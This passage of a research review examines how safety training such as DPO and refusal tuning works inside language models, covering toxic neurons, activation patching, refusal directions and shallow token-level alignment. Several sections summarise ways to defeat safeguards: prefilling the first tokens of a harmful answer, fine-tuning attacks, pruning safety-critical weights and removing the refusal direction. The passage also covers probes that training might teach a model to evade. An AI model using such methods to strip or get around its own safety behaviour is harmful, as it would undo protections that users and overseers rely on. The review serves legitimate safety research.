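The evidence from internal states carries over better. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, but not in its base model, safe and unsafe requests such as "design a cycle" and "design a bomb" form separate clusters. The separation is greatest in the later layers. This fits with *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026), which traces refusal signals to late MLP blocks and a small set of neurons.

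*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025), however, looked for separate safety directions in both weights and activations, with DPO among the training methods, and concluded that they are not linearly distinct. The two findings may be compatible, because a weight change can have a strong effect on unsafe requests while using directions that also serve other abilities.

The toy model's safety training is a form of suppression, but it differs from the bypass in GPT-2. In GPT-2, the keys barely changed and the residual stream moved away from them, whereas in the toy model the keys themselves change slightly, in directions that matter mainly for unsafe inputs. The fine-tuned matrix is the original plus $\Delta W$, so subtracting $\Delta W$ would restore the original. Jain and colleagues suggest that their results also imply a smaller role for Lee and colleagues' toxic regions, but this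 is speculative because the toy model's artificial language contains no insults.

### The first few words of an answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, examined where in an answer safety training has its effect. They gave the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B 330 harmful requests, each paired with a prewritten harmful answer. At each token of the answer, they measured the KL divergence between the base and chat versions' next-token predictions. The predictions differed far more over the first few tokens than over later ones.

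This matters because the probability of a whole answer is a product. If $h_1$ is the first token of a harmful answer and $h_{>1}$ is the rest, then

$$\pi(h\mid x) = \pi(h_1\mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1}\mid x, h_1).$$

Suppose a chat model produces the first token of a harmful answer with probability 0.5 and, given that token, the rest with probability 0.2. The full answer then has probability 0.1. Safety training can reduce this to 0.0002 by lowering only the first probability, to 0.001. But if a user can supply the first token, the model still produces the rest with probability 0.2.

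Qi and colleagues tested this by writing the start of the model's answers themselves. Llama-2-7B-Chat almost never gave harmful answers by default, but it did in 42.1% of cases when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer and in 57.0% when given the first 40. The Llama-2 base model, which has no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when its answers started with "I apologize, but I cannot". The base model had already learned from ordinary text how to continue a refusal, so safety training mainly needed to make it start one.

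The disagreement measurement is weaker evidence than these interventions. After the first 20 tokens of an answer, the next token is often easy to predict, so any two versions of a model might agree more at later positions. Running the same comparison on harmless answers would show how much of the pattern is specific to safety.

They also trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 artificial examples in which the answer begins harmfully and then switches to a refusal. When the model was given the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, this training reduced the rate of harmful answers from 57.0% to 4.5%, with little loss of general quality. The improved model was still vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples, so even this deeper training hadn't removed the ability to produce harmful answers.

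Fine-tuning attacks on the original chat model also mainly affect the opening of its answers. Six training steps on 100 harmful examples raised the share of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the model's predictions changed most at the first few tokens. When Qi and colleagues used a loss that penalises changes to the first five tokens most heavily, the same kind of attack raised the share to only 4.6%, compared with 88.9% for ordinary supervised fine-tuning. This loss could protect a company's fine-tuning service, but someone who has downloaded the weights can choose any loss.

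*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) refines this account by scoring how strongly training suppresses each token of an unsafe answer. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average score across three models was 3.3 after standard DPO and 9.0 after a staged version of the training. Standard DPO therefore has some effect deep into an answer, but much less than the staged version.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer and read the model's internal state at that point. The further the answer had gone, the more easily a simple classifier could use that state to tell harmful answers from harmless ones. A model may therefore still represent an answer as harmful while continuing it.

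The pattern may not apply to toxicity. Refusals usually begin with a stock phrase, and 96.1% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers to the harmful requests began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". A swear word, however, can appear anywhere in a sentence. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, DPO made GPT-2's continuations less toxic, even though the text it continued was often toxic already and there was no opening refusal phrase for the training to depend on.

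### A few percent of the weights and a single direction

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, found that refusal in the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2-chat depends on about 3% of the weights. Removing them raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0 to over 90% while barely reducing performance on ordinary tasks. Removing weights can't teach a model to answer such requests, so that ability must have survived safety training. Freezing the same weights did little to protect refusal from further fine-tuning, which suggests that the new training bypassed them.

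In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) checked whether such regions are a stable feature of a model. They repeated the search with ten sets of harmful requests and divided the number of weights found in every search by the number found in at least one. The two middle rows use the same two scoring methods as Wei and colleagues. The last column leaves out weights that also matter for ordinary tasks.

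| Model and scoring method | Overlap of ten regions | Without weights used for ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by change in loss | 35–46% | 21–26% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, by change in loss | 29–42% | 17–24% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, by change in layer output | 57–72% | 27–35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by change in layer output | 57–69% | 26–37% |

They conclude that current methods fail to identify a stable safety region. However, overlap among ten sets is a strict measure. If ten regions of equal size have an overlap of 29%, the weights common to all ten make up between 31% and 80% of each region, depending on how much the remaining weights overlap between regions. The results are consistent with a substantial common core plus other weights that vary with the requests the researchers used.

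*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports that refusal in chat models depends on one direction in the residual stream. Adding that direction made models refuse harmless requests. Removing it made them answer harmful requests that they had nearly always refused, which shows that they could still produce the answers.

In a later study, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as declining to help with a crime or saying that a question is incomplete. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between pairs of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, which corresponds to angles of roughly 53 to 66 degrees. Adding any of the directions raised the refusal rate in much the same way in Gemma-2, Llama-3 and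 Qwen models, but the style of the refusals depended on which direction was added. Removing the safety direction mostly stopped refusals on safety grounds, but the model still refused about 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond its abilities.

*Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, summarises other work that found families of directions that can control refusal, rather than a single one. It also notes that the single-direction result was first demonstrated in English.

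Recognising harm and refusing seem to be separate steps. According to *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), a model's internal state at the end of a request reflects whether the request is harmful, while its state a few tokens later, in the template text before the answer, reflects whether it will refuse. Removing those template tokens lowered Llama-3-8B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 96% to 58.9%. The single direction is therefore best understood as controlling refusal, with much of the model's information about harm encoded elsewhere.

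### Weights that refuse and weights that offend

Toxic parameters produce insulting or obscene words when active, so deleting them should make a model's language milder. Deleting refusal parameters, which help a model turn down requests, should instead make it comply more often. The GPT-2 model that Lee and colleagues studied had toxic parameters but no refusal training, while the four studies of chat models were mostly about refusal.

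How easily a chat model's refusals can be disabled doesn't show whether its toxic parameters survive. If every weight that promotes slurs were erased from a model, it might still refuse to write a phishing e-mail only until an attacker removed its refusal direction. It would then write a convincing one, but it still couldn't produce slurs. A model whose refusals withstand every known attack, meanwhile, might keep all its toxic vectors. To learn about toxicity, researchers have to disable refusal and then check whether toxic language appears, or examine the toxic vectors directly.

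Breaking refusal does show that the ability to comply survived safety training, but not which weights provide it.

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for those weights in Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models. They collected harmful answers from jailbroken versions of the models and calculated a score for each weight $w$,

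$$I(w) = w\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial w},$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on a harmful answer. Setting $w$ to zero changes the loss by roughly $-I(w)$. If a weight of 0.5 has a gradient of −0.2, its score is −0.1, and deleting it raises the loss by about 0.1, making the harmful answer less probable. The researchers deleted the weights with the most negative scores, except those that mattered for ordinary tasks.

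Deleting between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in an 8B model, sharply reduced harmful answers. The pruned models often went back to refusing even after an attacker had started the answer for them. They also refused more harmless requests, such as some questions about money. When the researchers disabled refusal as well, the models often responded to harmful requests with incoherent text, so the deleted weights must do more than hold back refusal.

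Weights identified from one kind of harm, such as writing malware, also mattered for others, including hate speech. This does not establish a connection between those weights and toxic vectors, because the test scored how fully the model complied with a request for hate speech, not how toxic its wording was. Comparing the deleted weights with the value vectors that promote slurs would show whether they overlap.

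The study also suggests that safety training may change harmful weights. The researchers could delete the ability to give harmful answers with less damage to other abilities in chat models than in base models. In a series of OLMo-3-7B checkpoints, this separation between harmful and other abilities was clearest after preference training. In the checkpoint after SFT, it largely disappeared when the researchers disabled refusal. Orgad and colleagues infer that safety training concentrates the harmful ability in fewer weights, but they acknowledge that they can't easily rule out extra training of any kind as the cause.

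Training the pruned models on a few harmful examples largely restored their harmful answers, so pruning had not removed the ability to produce them. The models could also still explain why a request was dangerous, so they retained the underlying knowledge.

### English training and 17 languages

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained six models with DPO on Lee and colleagues' 24,576 English pairs. They then tested the models in 17 languages, using about 1,000 prompts in each that were designed to draw out toxic text. The table shows how often a model wrote at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries. Perspective scored the continuations for toxicity, and the rates are averaged over the languages.

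| Model | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM, 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM, 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23, 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The larger models improved less, probably because the researchers updated all the weights in the two smallest models but trained only small add-on matrices, under 2% of the weights, in the others. Perplexity rose in all six models, and mGPT's went from 18.7 to 23.7.

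To explain the transfer, Li, Yong and Bach looked for toxic vectors in mGPT, a multilingual model that resembles GPT-2. They trained a probe on English comments and took the 100 value vectors closest to it. Of these, 36 belonged to neurons with positive average activations on the English test prompts. Several of the vectors promote related words in many languages, such as one that promotes "sex" and its Russian, Spanish and Italian equivalents.

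The neurons' keys are also shared across languages. Before DPO, the 36 neurons fired on toxic prompts in many languages, and after DPO their average activations were lower in all 17. A toxic neuron found with English data can therefore fire on an insulting context in Spanish and promote Spanish swear words. If English training makes that neuron fire less on English insults, it should also fire less on Spanish ones, as long as the model represents both in a similar way.

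In an invented example, the dot product with a toxic neuron's key is 3 for an English insult, 2.5 for its Spanish translation and 1.5 for its Hindi translation. English DPO lowers these values by 2, 1.8 and 0.4. The reduction is smallest for Hindi because the Hindi residual stream is less similar to the English one than the Spanish one is. The neuron's input falls by 72% in Spanish but only 27% in Hindi.

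Toxicity tended to fall by a larger percentage in languages where mGPT's internal states more accurately matched English sentences with their translations (correlation 0.73). Spanish, Italian and Portuguese were among the languages that improved most, while Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech improved least. Perspective's weaknesses could affect this ranking, since it has missed obvious abuse in Hindi.

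The evidence that these 36 neurons cause the transfer is incomplete. When Li, Yong and Bach lowered the neurons' activations directly, average toxicity across the languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032, which shows that the neurons can influence toxicity in every language. But lowering an activation far enough makes it strongly negative, and the neuron then pushes the output away from toxic words, which DPO does not need to do to bypass it.

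Activations may also drop after DPO partly because the model writes politer text. The averages cover the 20 tokens after each prompt, so the toxic neurons may activate less simply because those tokens are harmless. Running both models on identical text would show how much of the drop comes from the change in text. Activation patching would then show how much of the improvement passes through the 36 neurons.

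Vectors shared across languages are consistent with either suppression or removal, because if DPO had erased a vector that promotes swear words in ten languages, toxicity would also have fallen in all ten. The evidence for bypass in mGPT is the lower activations and the similarity to GPT-2, and it does not include a relearning test in any language.

Earlier studies that Li, Yong and Bach cite found that training a model in English to refuse malicious instructions transfers poorly to other languages, even widely used ones like Chinese. Training to reduce toxicity may transfer better because it acts on neurons that pretraining had already made multilingual, whereas refusal has to be learned during fine-tuning, mostly from English examples. The neuron analysis covers only mGPT, and the newest models in the toxicity tests date from 2024. Orgad and colleagues' more recent results concern sharing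 between kinds of harm, not between languages, so they don't show whether current models have multilingual toxic vectors.

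## Toxic neurons explain a small part of DPO's effect (November 2024 to 2025)

Lee and colleagues had shown that GPT-2's toxic neurons fire less after DPO, but not how much of the drop in toxicity this causes. Yang and colleagues, including Lee, measured it in a paper that first appeared in November 2024, with a conference version a year later. They used DPO to train GPT-2 medium, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B on the 24,576 preference pairs from the original study. Toxic neurons accounted for less than a quarter of the drop in toxicity in GPT-2, and for even less in the other three models.

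### Patching the toxic neurons

Yang and colleagues used activation patching on the 256 most toxic neurons in each original model, those whose value vectors were closest to the model's probe. They set each neuron's activation to its average after DPO. If DPO worked mainly by quieting toxic neurons, this patch should lower toxicity nearly as much as DPO does.

In GPT-2 medium, DPO lowered the average toxicity score from 0.545 to 0.210, but the patch lowered it only to 0.465. The toxic neurons' share of the effect is therefore

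$$\frac{0.545-0.465}{0.545-0.210} = \frac{0.080}{0.335} = 23.9\%.$$

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | 256 neurons patched | Share of DPO's effect | Share for neurons with toxic tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% | 19.7% (59 neurons) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.14% | 1.96% (7 neurons) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.47% | 0.41% (3 neurons) |
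| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% | 0.63% (14 neurons) |

The last column uses a narrower definition, which counts a neuron as toxic only if GPT-4o judged at least one of its top ten tokens toxic. In GPT-2, 59 such neurons accounted for most of the effect of the 256. In Mistral, 14 such neurons had almost no effect, so most of the 16.5% must come from neurons whose token lists look harmless.

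Some of these figures are uncertain. The paper gives no error bars, so the drops of 0.008 and 0.006 behind the Llama and Gemma shares could be zero. Mistral's score after DPO is 0.191 in the main results but 0.221 in the appendix, and using the appendix score would raise its share to 18.2%. Neither problem changes the conclusion, and Yang and colleagues saw similar results with 128 neurons, the number used in the original study.

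Using averages probably doesn't make toxic neurons look less important than they are. Suppose a neuron's activation is 15 on one token in 50 and −0.1 on the rest, and DPO lowers the 15 to 10. Its average after DPO is about 0.1. A patch that holds it at 0.1 on every token makes it far less active on insulting text than DPO did, so the patch should overstate the contribution of neurons like this.

### Why earlier versions reported 31.8% and 4.9%

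Earlier versions of the paper gave different figures. A workshop version, *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, attributes 31.8% of the toxicity reduction to deactivated toxic neurons. *Beyond Toxic Neurons* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, December 2024) puts the figure at 4.9%, as does another version, *Toxic Neurons Aren't Enough to Explain DPO*.

Both figures come from projections, not from the toxicity of patched models. For each neuron, the researchers calculated how much less it adds to the residual stream in the direction of the probe $\mathbf{w}$ after DPO:

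$$\Delta_i = m_i\,\frac{\mathbf{v}_i\cdot\mathbf{w}}{\|\mathbf{w}\|} - m'_i\,\frac{\mathbf{v}'_i\cdot\mathbf{w}}{\|\mathbf{w}\|}.$$

Here $m_i$ and $\mathbf{v}_i$ are the neuron's average activation and value vector before DPO, and $m'_i$ and $\mathbf{v}'_i$ are the same quantities after it. The toxic neurons' share of the total counts only what each neuron adds directly. Patching also captures how later layers respond, and it measures the generated text, so there is no reason to expect the two methods to give the same result.

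The abstracts don't explain why the two projection figures differ so much. The versions may use different definitions of a toxic neuron or different totals as the denominator. The choice of total matters because many neurons move towards the toxic direction during DPO, partly offsetting the reductions. If the reductions add up to 100 and the increases to 80, the net reduction is 20. Toxic neurons that contribute 5 then account for 5% of the reductions but 25% of the net change. The patching figures avoid this choice by dividing by DPO's measured effect on the output, so they are better to cite.

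### Small shifts in nearly every neuron

DPO barely changed the value vectors in any of the four models, but it changed the activations more. The average activation shift ranged from 0.66% in Llama to 16.71% in Mistral, and some neurons shifted much more.

After DPO, 58% of GPT-2's neurons added less to the residual stream in the toxic direction, and the other 42% added more. In the other three models, 52% to 53% added less. The net change was negligible in roughly the first ten layers and tended to grow in later ones. Yang and colleagues note that the growth may be partly because their probe comes from the last layer.

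They describe DPO as balancing opposing effects to produce a net reduction in toxicity. This makes the process sound more organised than their data suggest, because random changes would also move about half of the neurons in each direction. In the appendix, they call the activation shifts largely random and report that the correlation between a neuron's shift and its alignment with the probe was at most 0.004 in any model, so training apparently didn't single out toxic neurons.

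A small imbalance can matter when there are enough neurons. In GPT-2, 57,501 neurons moved away from the toxic direction and 40,803 moved towards it. If each moved by 0.001 (an invented figure), the net shift away from toxicity would be about 17, even though no single neuron changed noticeably.

### Four groups of neurons

Yang and colleagues divided the neurons that moved away from the toxic direction into four groups with two-letter labels. The first letter shows whether the value vector points towards toxicity (T) or away from it (A), and the second shows whether the neuron's average activation before DPO was positive (P) or negative (N).

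| Group | Value vector points | Activation before DPO | Change during DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| TP | towards toxicity | positive | falls |
| TN | towards toxicity | negative | falls further |
| AP | away from toxicity | positive | rises |
| AN | away from toxicity | negative | rises |

The last column follows from the definitions. Since the value vectors barely changed,

$$\Delta_i \approx \big(m_i - m'_i\big)\,\frac{\mathbf{v}_i\cdot\mathbf{w}}{\|\mathbf{w}\|}.$$

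Every neuron in the four groups has a positive $\Delta_i$, so its activation must have fallen if its value vector points towards toxicity and risen if the vector points away. Yang and colleagues' pattern therefore follows almost inevitably from the sign of $\Delta_i$, although they present it as a finding about DPO.

They then patched the groups into the original models, adding one group at a time. The table gives the toxicity score at each stage, with the share of DPO's effect in brackets.

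| Groups patched | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TP | 0.407 (41%) | 0.488 (3%) | 0.470 (7%) | 0.502 (2%) |
| TP, AN | 0.216 (98%) | 0.465 (12%) | 0.337 (62%) | 0.307 (63%) |
| TP, AN, TN | 0.194 (105%) | 0.391 (41%) | 0.307 (74%) | 0.238 (85%) |
| All four | 0.139 (121%) | 0.278 (85%) | 0.260 (94%) | 0.138 (117%) |

Lee and colleagues' explanation covers only the TP group. In GPT-2, this group has the largest effect for its size, and patching about 4,000 TP neurons reproduced 41% of DPO's effect. In Llama, patching about 61,000 TP neurons had no more effect than patching the 256 toxic neurons.

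These shares don't measure each group's separate importance. In Mistral, the whole TP group reduced toxicity by 0.005, but the 256 toxic neurons reduced it by 0.052. The effects of different neurons therefore interact, and the AN group might have looked less important if the researchers had added it last.

Patching all four groups lowered the word-overlap score, F1, by 5% to 12%, depending on the model. Perplexity hardly changed, which is puzzling because the patch, taken literally, holds more than half of a model's MLP neurons at fixed values, so they can no longer respond to the text. In GPT-2, 90% of the patched neurons have negative activations, which vary little anyway, but this doesn't explain the result in Llama or Mistral. Perhaps the patch added the average change to each activation instead of replacing the activation with a fixed value. It would then suppress toxic neurons less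 thoroughly than in the earlier example.

### Mirror-image neurons in gated models

Llama, Gemma and Mistral use gated MLPs, in which the sign of a neuron is arbitrary. One can write the output of a neuron with gate weights $\mathbf{a}_i$ and linear weights $\mathbf{b}_i$ in two ways:

$$\sigma(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{a}_i)\,(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{b}_i)\,\mathbf{v}_i = \sigma(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{a}_i)\,\big(\mathbf{x}\cdot(-\mathbf{b}_i)\big)\,(-\mathbf{v}_i).$$

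Reversing both $\mathbf{b}_i$ and $\mathbf{v}_i$ changes nothing about what the model computes, but it turns a TP neuron into an AN neuron and a TN neuron into an AP neuron. Training has no reason to prefer either version, so one would expect the paired groups to be the same size. They nearly are:

| Model | TP | AN | TN | AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium (no gates) | 6.9% | 50.9% | 39.1% | 3.2% |
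| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.4% | 25.5% | 24.4% | 24.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 28.8% | 28.6% | 21.3% | 21.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 29.7% | 29.8% | 20.3% | 20.2% |

In the gated models, the four groups of neurons form two pairs by their effect on toxicity. TP and AN neurons pushed the output towards toxicity on average before DPO and do so less after it, while TN and AP neurons pushed the output away from toxicity and do so more after DPO. Yang and colleagues pair the groups differently, describing TP and TN as reducing toxicity and AP and AN as promoting "anti-toxicity".

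The symmetry also means that the patching test of toxic neurons missed some neurons that can promote toxic words. Yang and colleagues list neuron 14671 in layer 25 of Llama as anti-toxic because its value vector promotes swear words when reversed. But whenever the neuron's activation is negative, it adds the reversed vector and so promotes swear words, as a toxic neuron would. The 256 neurons in the test don't include neurons like this one because the researchers ranked neurons by how closely their value vectors matched the probe's direction, so vectors pointing the opposite way ranked lowest.

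If the mirror images matter as much as the neurons in the test, the shares would roughly double, to about 6% in Llama, 5% in Gemma and a third in Mistral. Toxic neurons would still explain less than half of DPO's effect. This objection doesn't affect the 23.9% for GPT-2, because GPT-2 has no gates and GELU treats positive and negative inputs differently.

### Patching only the neurons that moved the right way

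The evidence for the four groups is weaker than the evidence against the toxic neurons, because Yang and colleagues chose the groups after seeing which neurons had moved away from toxicity. Suppose fine-tuning on cooking recipes moved 5,000 neurons away from the toxic direction by 0.01 each and another 5,000 towards it by the same amount, for a net change of zero. Patching only the first 5,000 would shift the residual stream by 50 away from toxicity, and the model's toxicity would probably fall, even though the recipes had taught it nothing about toxicity.

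Yang and colleagues acknowledge part of this, saying that the patch probably beats DPO in some models because it leaves out the neurons that moved the wrong way. As a check, they patched only those neurons, and toxicity rose in all four models. This confirms that projections onto the probe predict effects on the output, but random shifts would pass the same check.

The table adds the change in toxicity from patching the neurons that moved away from the toxic direction to the change from patching those that moved towards it. The sum is a rough estimate of what all the MLP neurons contribute.

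| Model | Neurons that moved away | Neurons that moved towards | Sum | DPO's actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | −0.406 | +0.308 | −0.098 | −0.335 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.218 | +0.040 | −0.178 | −0.255 |
| Gemma-2-2B | −0.228 | +0.198 | −0.030 | −0.243 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.369 | +0.104 | −0.265 | −0.316 |

By this estimate, average shifts in MLP neurons explain most of DPO's effect in Mistral and Llama, but less than a third in GPT-2 and about an eighth in Gemma. The rest of the effect could come from attention, which Yang and colleagues didn't patch, or from changes that differ between prompts and disappear when averaged.

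The estimate is crude because toxicity scores can't go above 1 and the neurons interact. It is least reliable for GPT-2, where the second patch also raised perplexity from about 22 to over 400, leaving the model's output barely coherent. Patching every MLP neuron at once would measure their combined effect directly, but the paper doesn't report this. A comparison with a model fine-tuned on harmless data would show how much of the four-group result depends on selection.

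### One probe for several kinds of toxicity

The groups also depend on a single probe. If slurs, threats and sexual language have different directions in the residual stream, a neuron might reduce one kind of toxicity while increasing another. Yang and colleagues examined this in GPT-2 using three SVD directions that promote strong swear words, mild insults and sexual terms, similar to those of Lee and colleagues.

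They found that 74.7% of the model's value vectors point towards at least one of these directions and away from another. After DPO, 74.3% of neurons had moved towards toxicity along one direction and away from it along another. They concluded that they couldn't sort neurons into coherent groups this way and went back to the single probe.

Both percentages are almost exactly what chance would produce. Three unrelated signs all match a quarter of the time, so they conflict in 75% of cases. For most neurons, it therefore seems to matter very little whether the value vector points slightly towards or slightly away from a toxic direction. A different but equally accurate probe might put many of them in other groups. The 256 neurons closest to the probe are a more meaningful set, because their alignment is much stronger.

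The result suggests that the four groups are a way of accounting for a change along one chosen direction, not parts of the model with separate functions. Later researchers have tried to edit toxicity out of a model using several directions at once.

### Changing activations by 1%

Yang and colleagues turned their account into a method for reducing toxicity without training. It needs only the probe and the model's activations before DPO, so it avoids the problem of choosing neurons by their behaviour after DPO. The method changes each selected activation by a small fraction $\alpha$:

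$$m^{\text{edit}}_{\text{TP}} = (1-\alpha)\,m, \quad m^{\text{edit}}_{\text{TN}} = (1+\alpha)\,m, \quad m^{\text{edit}}_{\text{AP}} = (1+\alpha)\,m, \quad m^{\text{edit}}_{\text{AN}} = (1-\alpha)\,m.$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$, a TP neuron's activation goes from 2.00 to 1.98 and a TN neuron's from −0.100 to −0.101. The four cases amount to one rule, which is to lower the activation if the value vector points towards the probe and raise it if the vector points away:

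$$m_i^{\text{edit}} = m_i - \alpha\,|m_i|\,\operatorname{sign}(\mathbf{v}_i\cdot\mathbf{w}).$$

A second setting, $\beta$, is the fraction of neurons to edit in each group. Yang and colleagues preferred 55% and chose the neurons by their cosine similarity with the probe. The table gives the toxicity score followed by F1, and a higher F1 is better.

| Model | No treatment | DPO | Edit, β = 0.55 | Edit, β = 0.8 |
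|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 / 0.193 | 0.210 / 0.195 | 0.203 / 0.183 | 0.123 / 0.179 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 / 0.225 | 0.241 / 0.221 | 0.241 / 0.196 | 0.045 / 0.186 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 / 0.231 | 0.245 / 0.228 | 0.216 / 0.210 | 0.199 / 0.188 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 / 0.221 | 0.191 / 0.223 | 0.125 / 0.202 | 0.038 / 0.179 |

Editing 55% of neurons reduced toxicity clearly more than DPO did in Mistral, slightly more in GPT-2 and Gemma, and no more in Llama. The edit lowered F1 by 5% to 13%, while DPO lowered it by less than 2% in Llama and Gemma and raised it slightly in GPT-2 and Mistral. (The 13% figure stays about the same using the appendix's starting F1 for Mistral, 0.231.) The edit did better than DPO on perplexity. In Llama, DPO roughly doubled perplexity, from 7.0 to 14.7, while the edit raised it only to 7.1. Editing 80% of neurons nearly eliminated toxicity in Llama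 and Mistral but lowered their F1 by 17% and 19%.

A variant without a probe uses the difference between the average stored vectors of five toxic tokens and five friendly ones, such as "hello" and "peace". At 55%, it reduced toxicity less than DPO in all four models. At 80%, it reduced Llama's toxicity to 0.116 but increased its perplexity nearly 50-fold (log perplexity rose from 1.94 to 5.82), so the method doesn't always preserve text quality.

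Tiny edits have a large effect because they all push the same way. Suppose 50,000 neurons have activations of size 0.1, and each value vector has a component of 0.05 along the probe, towards or away from it. A 1% edit moves each neuron's contribution by

$$0.01 \times 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.00005,$$

which adds up to 2.5 over all of them. If the edits had random signs, most would cancel and the typical total would be only about 0.01.

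DPO doesn't do this, since nearly half of its shifts go in the wrong direction and the shifts have almost no correlation with the probe. The edit is closer to subtracting the probe vector from the residual stream, spread across every layer. The edit's success shows that small coordinated changes can lower toxicity as much as DPO does, but not that DPO works by the same mechanism.

### What the patching test refutes

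The test refutes the claim that DPO reduces toxicity mainly by suppressing a small set of toxic neurons. In GPT-2, the model for which Lee and colleagues made the claim, about three-quarters of the effect comes from outside that set. This conclusion doesn't depend on the four groups, the editing method or any theory of what the other neurons do.

Much of the original account still holds. The toxic neurons fire less after DPO, and in GPT-2 this helps reduce toxicity. The weights barely change, which Yang and colleagues confirmed in three more models. DPO still adds an offset to the residual stream, but the offset probably lowers toxicity in other ways besides moving the stream out of the toxic neurons' activation regions. For example, an offset $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ that reaches the last layer changes the score of a swear word with stored vector $\mathbf{e}_w$ by $\boldsymbol{\delta}\cdot\mathbf{e}_w$,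 whether or not any toxic neuron fires. DPO still works by suppression, but bypassing toxic neurons is only a small part of its effect.

Yang and colleagues infer that the harmful abilities are "merely thinly masked" and that small disruptions anywhere in the model could bring them back. The claim of thin masking fits the evidence, since the toxic value vectors are still there and Lee and colleagues restored GPT-2's toxicity by changing seven neurons. But Yang and colleagues didn't try to restore toxicity, so their experiments don't show that small disruptions anywhere would do it. A change spread over tens of thousands of neurons might even be harder to undo by accident, because disrupting any few hundred would reverse only a little of it. An attacker who shifts many neurons in the same direction, or who retrains the model, wouldn't have this difficulty.

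The paper also provides no direct evidence about SFT. Yang and colleagues expect similar neuron groups in SFT-trained models but leave testing this to future work.

### Reading toxicity from the model after DPO

If DPO only masks toxicity, a probe should still be able to detect it inside the model. Wehner and Fritz (2025) tested this in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* while studying a risk of using probes as a training signal. A model trained this way might learn to evade the probe while staying toxic.

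They used a version of Google's small Gemma-3-1B model that had no safety training. The model wrote five responses to each of 10,000 toxic comments from a public dataset, and either a probe or Detoxify's text classifier scored them. The response with the lowest score became the preferred answer, and the one with the highest became the rejected answer. They then trained the model on these pairs with the ordinary DPO loss.

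They measured how well a probe still works by the area under its ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen toxic response higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. They tested probes that had not been used in the training, and new probes trained afterwards on the fine-tuned model.

| How the pairs were chosen | Toxic responses | AUC, unused older probes | AUC, newly trained probes |
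|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Before DPO training, 23% of responses were toxic. All three versions of DPO reduced that share, but afterwards a probe could still distinguish toxic responses from harmless ones much better than chance. When a probe had chosen the preference pairs, detection was nearly perfect.

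Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training on probe scores favors keeping the features that the probe uses. This is hard to reconcile with their method, because the probe only sorted responses before training began, and the DPO loss depended on the text of the pairs, just as it did with the classifier. Training on pairs that differ in what the probe detects might still help preserve those features, but the experiment doesn't isolate that effect.

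Chance could also explain much of the difference. Wehner and Fritz ran each version once and describe their results as noisy. They measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the three models gave 11, 14 and 15 toxic responses. If the AUCs come from the same prompts, the figure of 0.770 is based on 11 toxic responses and has a standard error of about 0.09. Newly trained probes also did worse than older ones on the fine-tuned model, which is odd. They may have had too few toxic examples to learn from, since at a rate of 11%, a training set of 500 responses contains only about 55. The remaining toxic responses may also have been milder and so harder to detect.

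In their SFT experiment, they tested whether a model could learn from toxic comments without becoming more toxic. They added the probe's toxicity estimate to the loss as a penalty, so here training could change the model's internal states to lower that estimate. Ordinary SFT on the comments raised the toxic share from 22% to 38%, and SFT with the penalty still raised it to 35%. Newly trained probes had AUCs between 0.957 and 0.973 in every version. The training had lowered the probe scores without changing their order much, so a lower threshold restored most of the accuracy.

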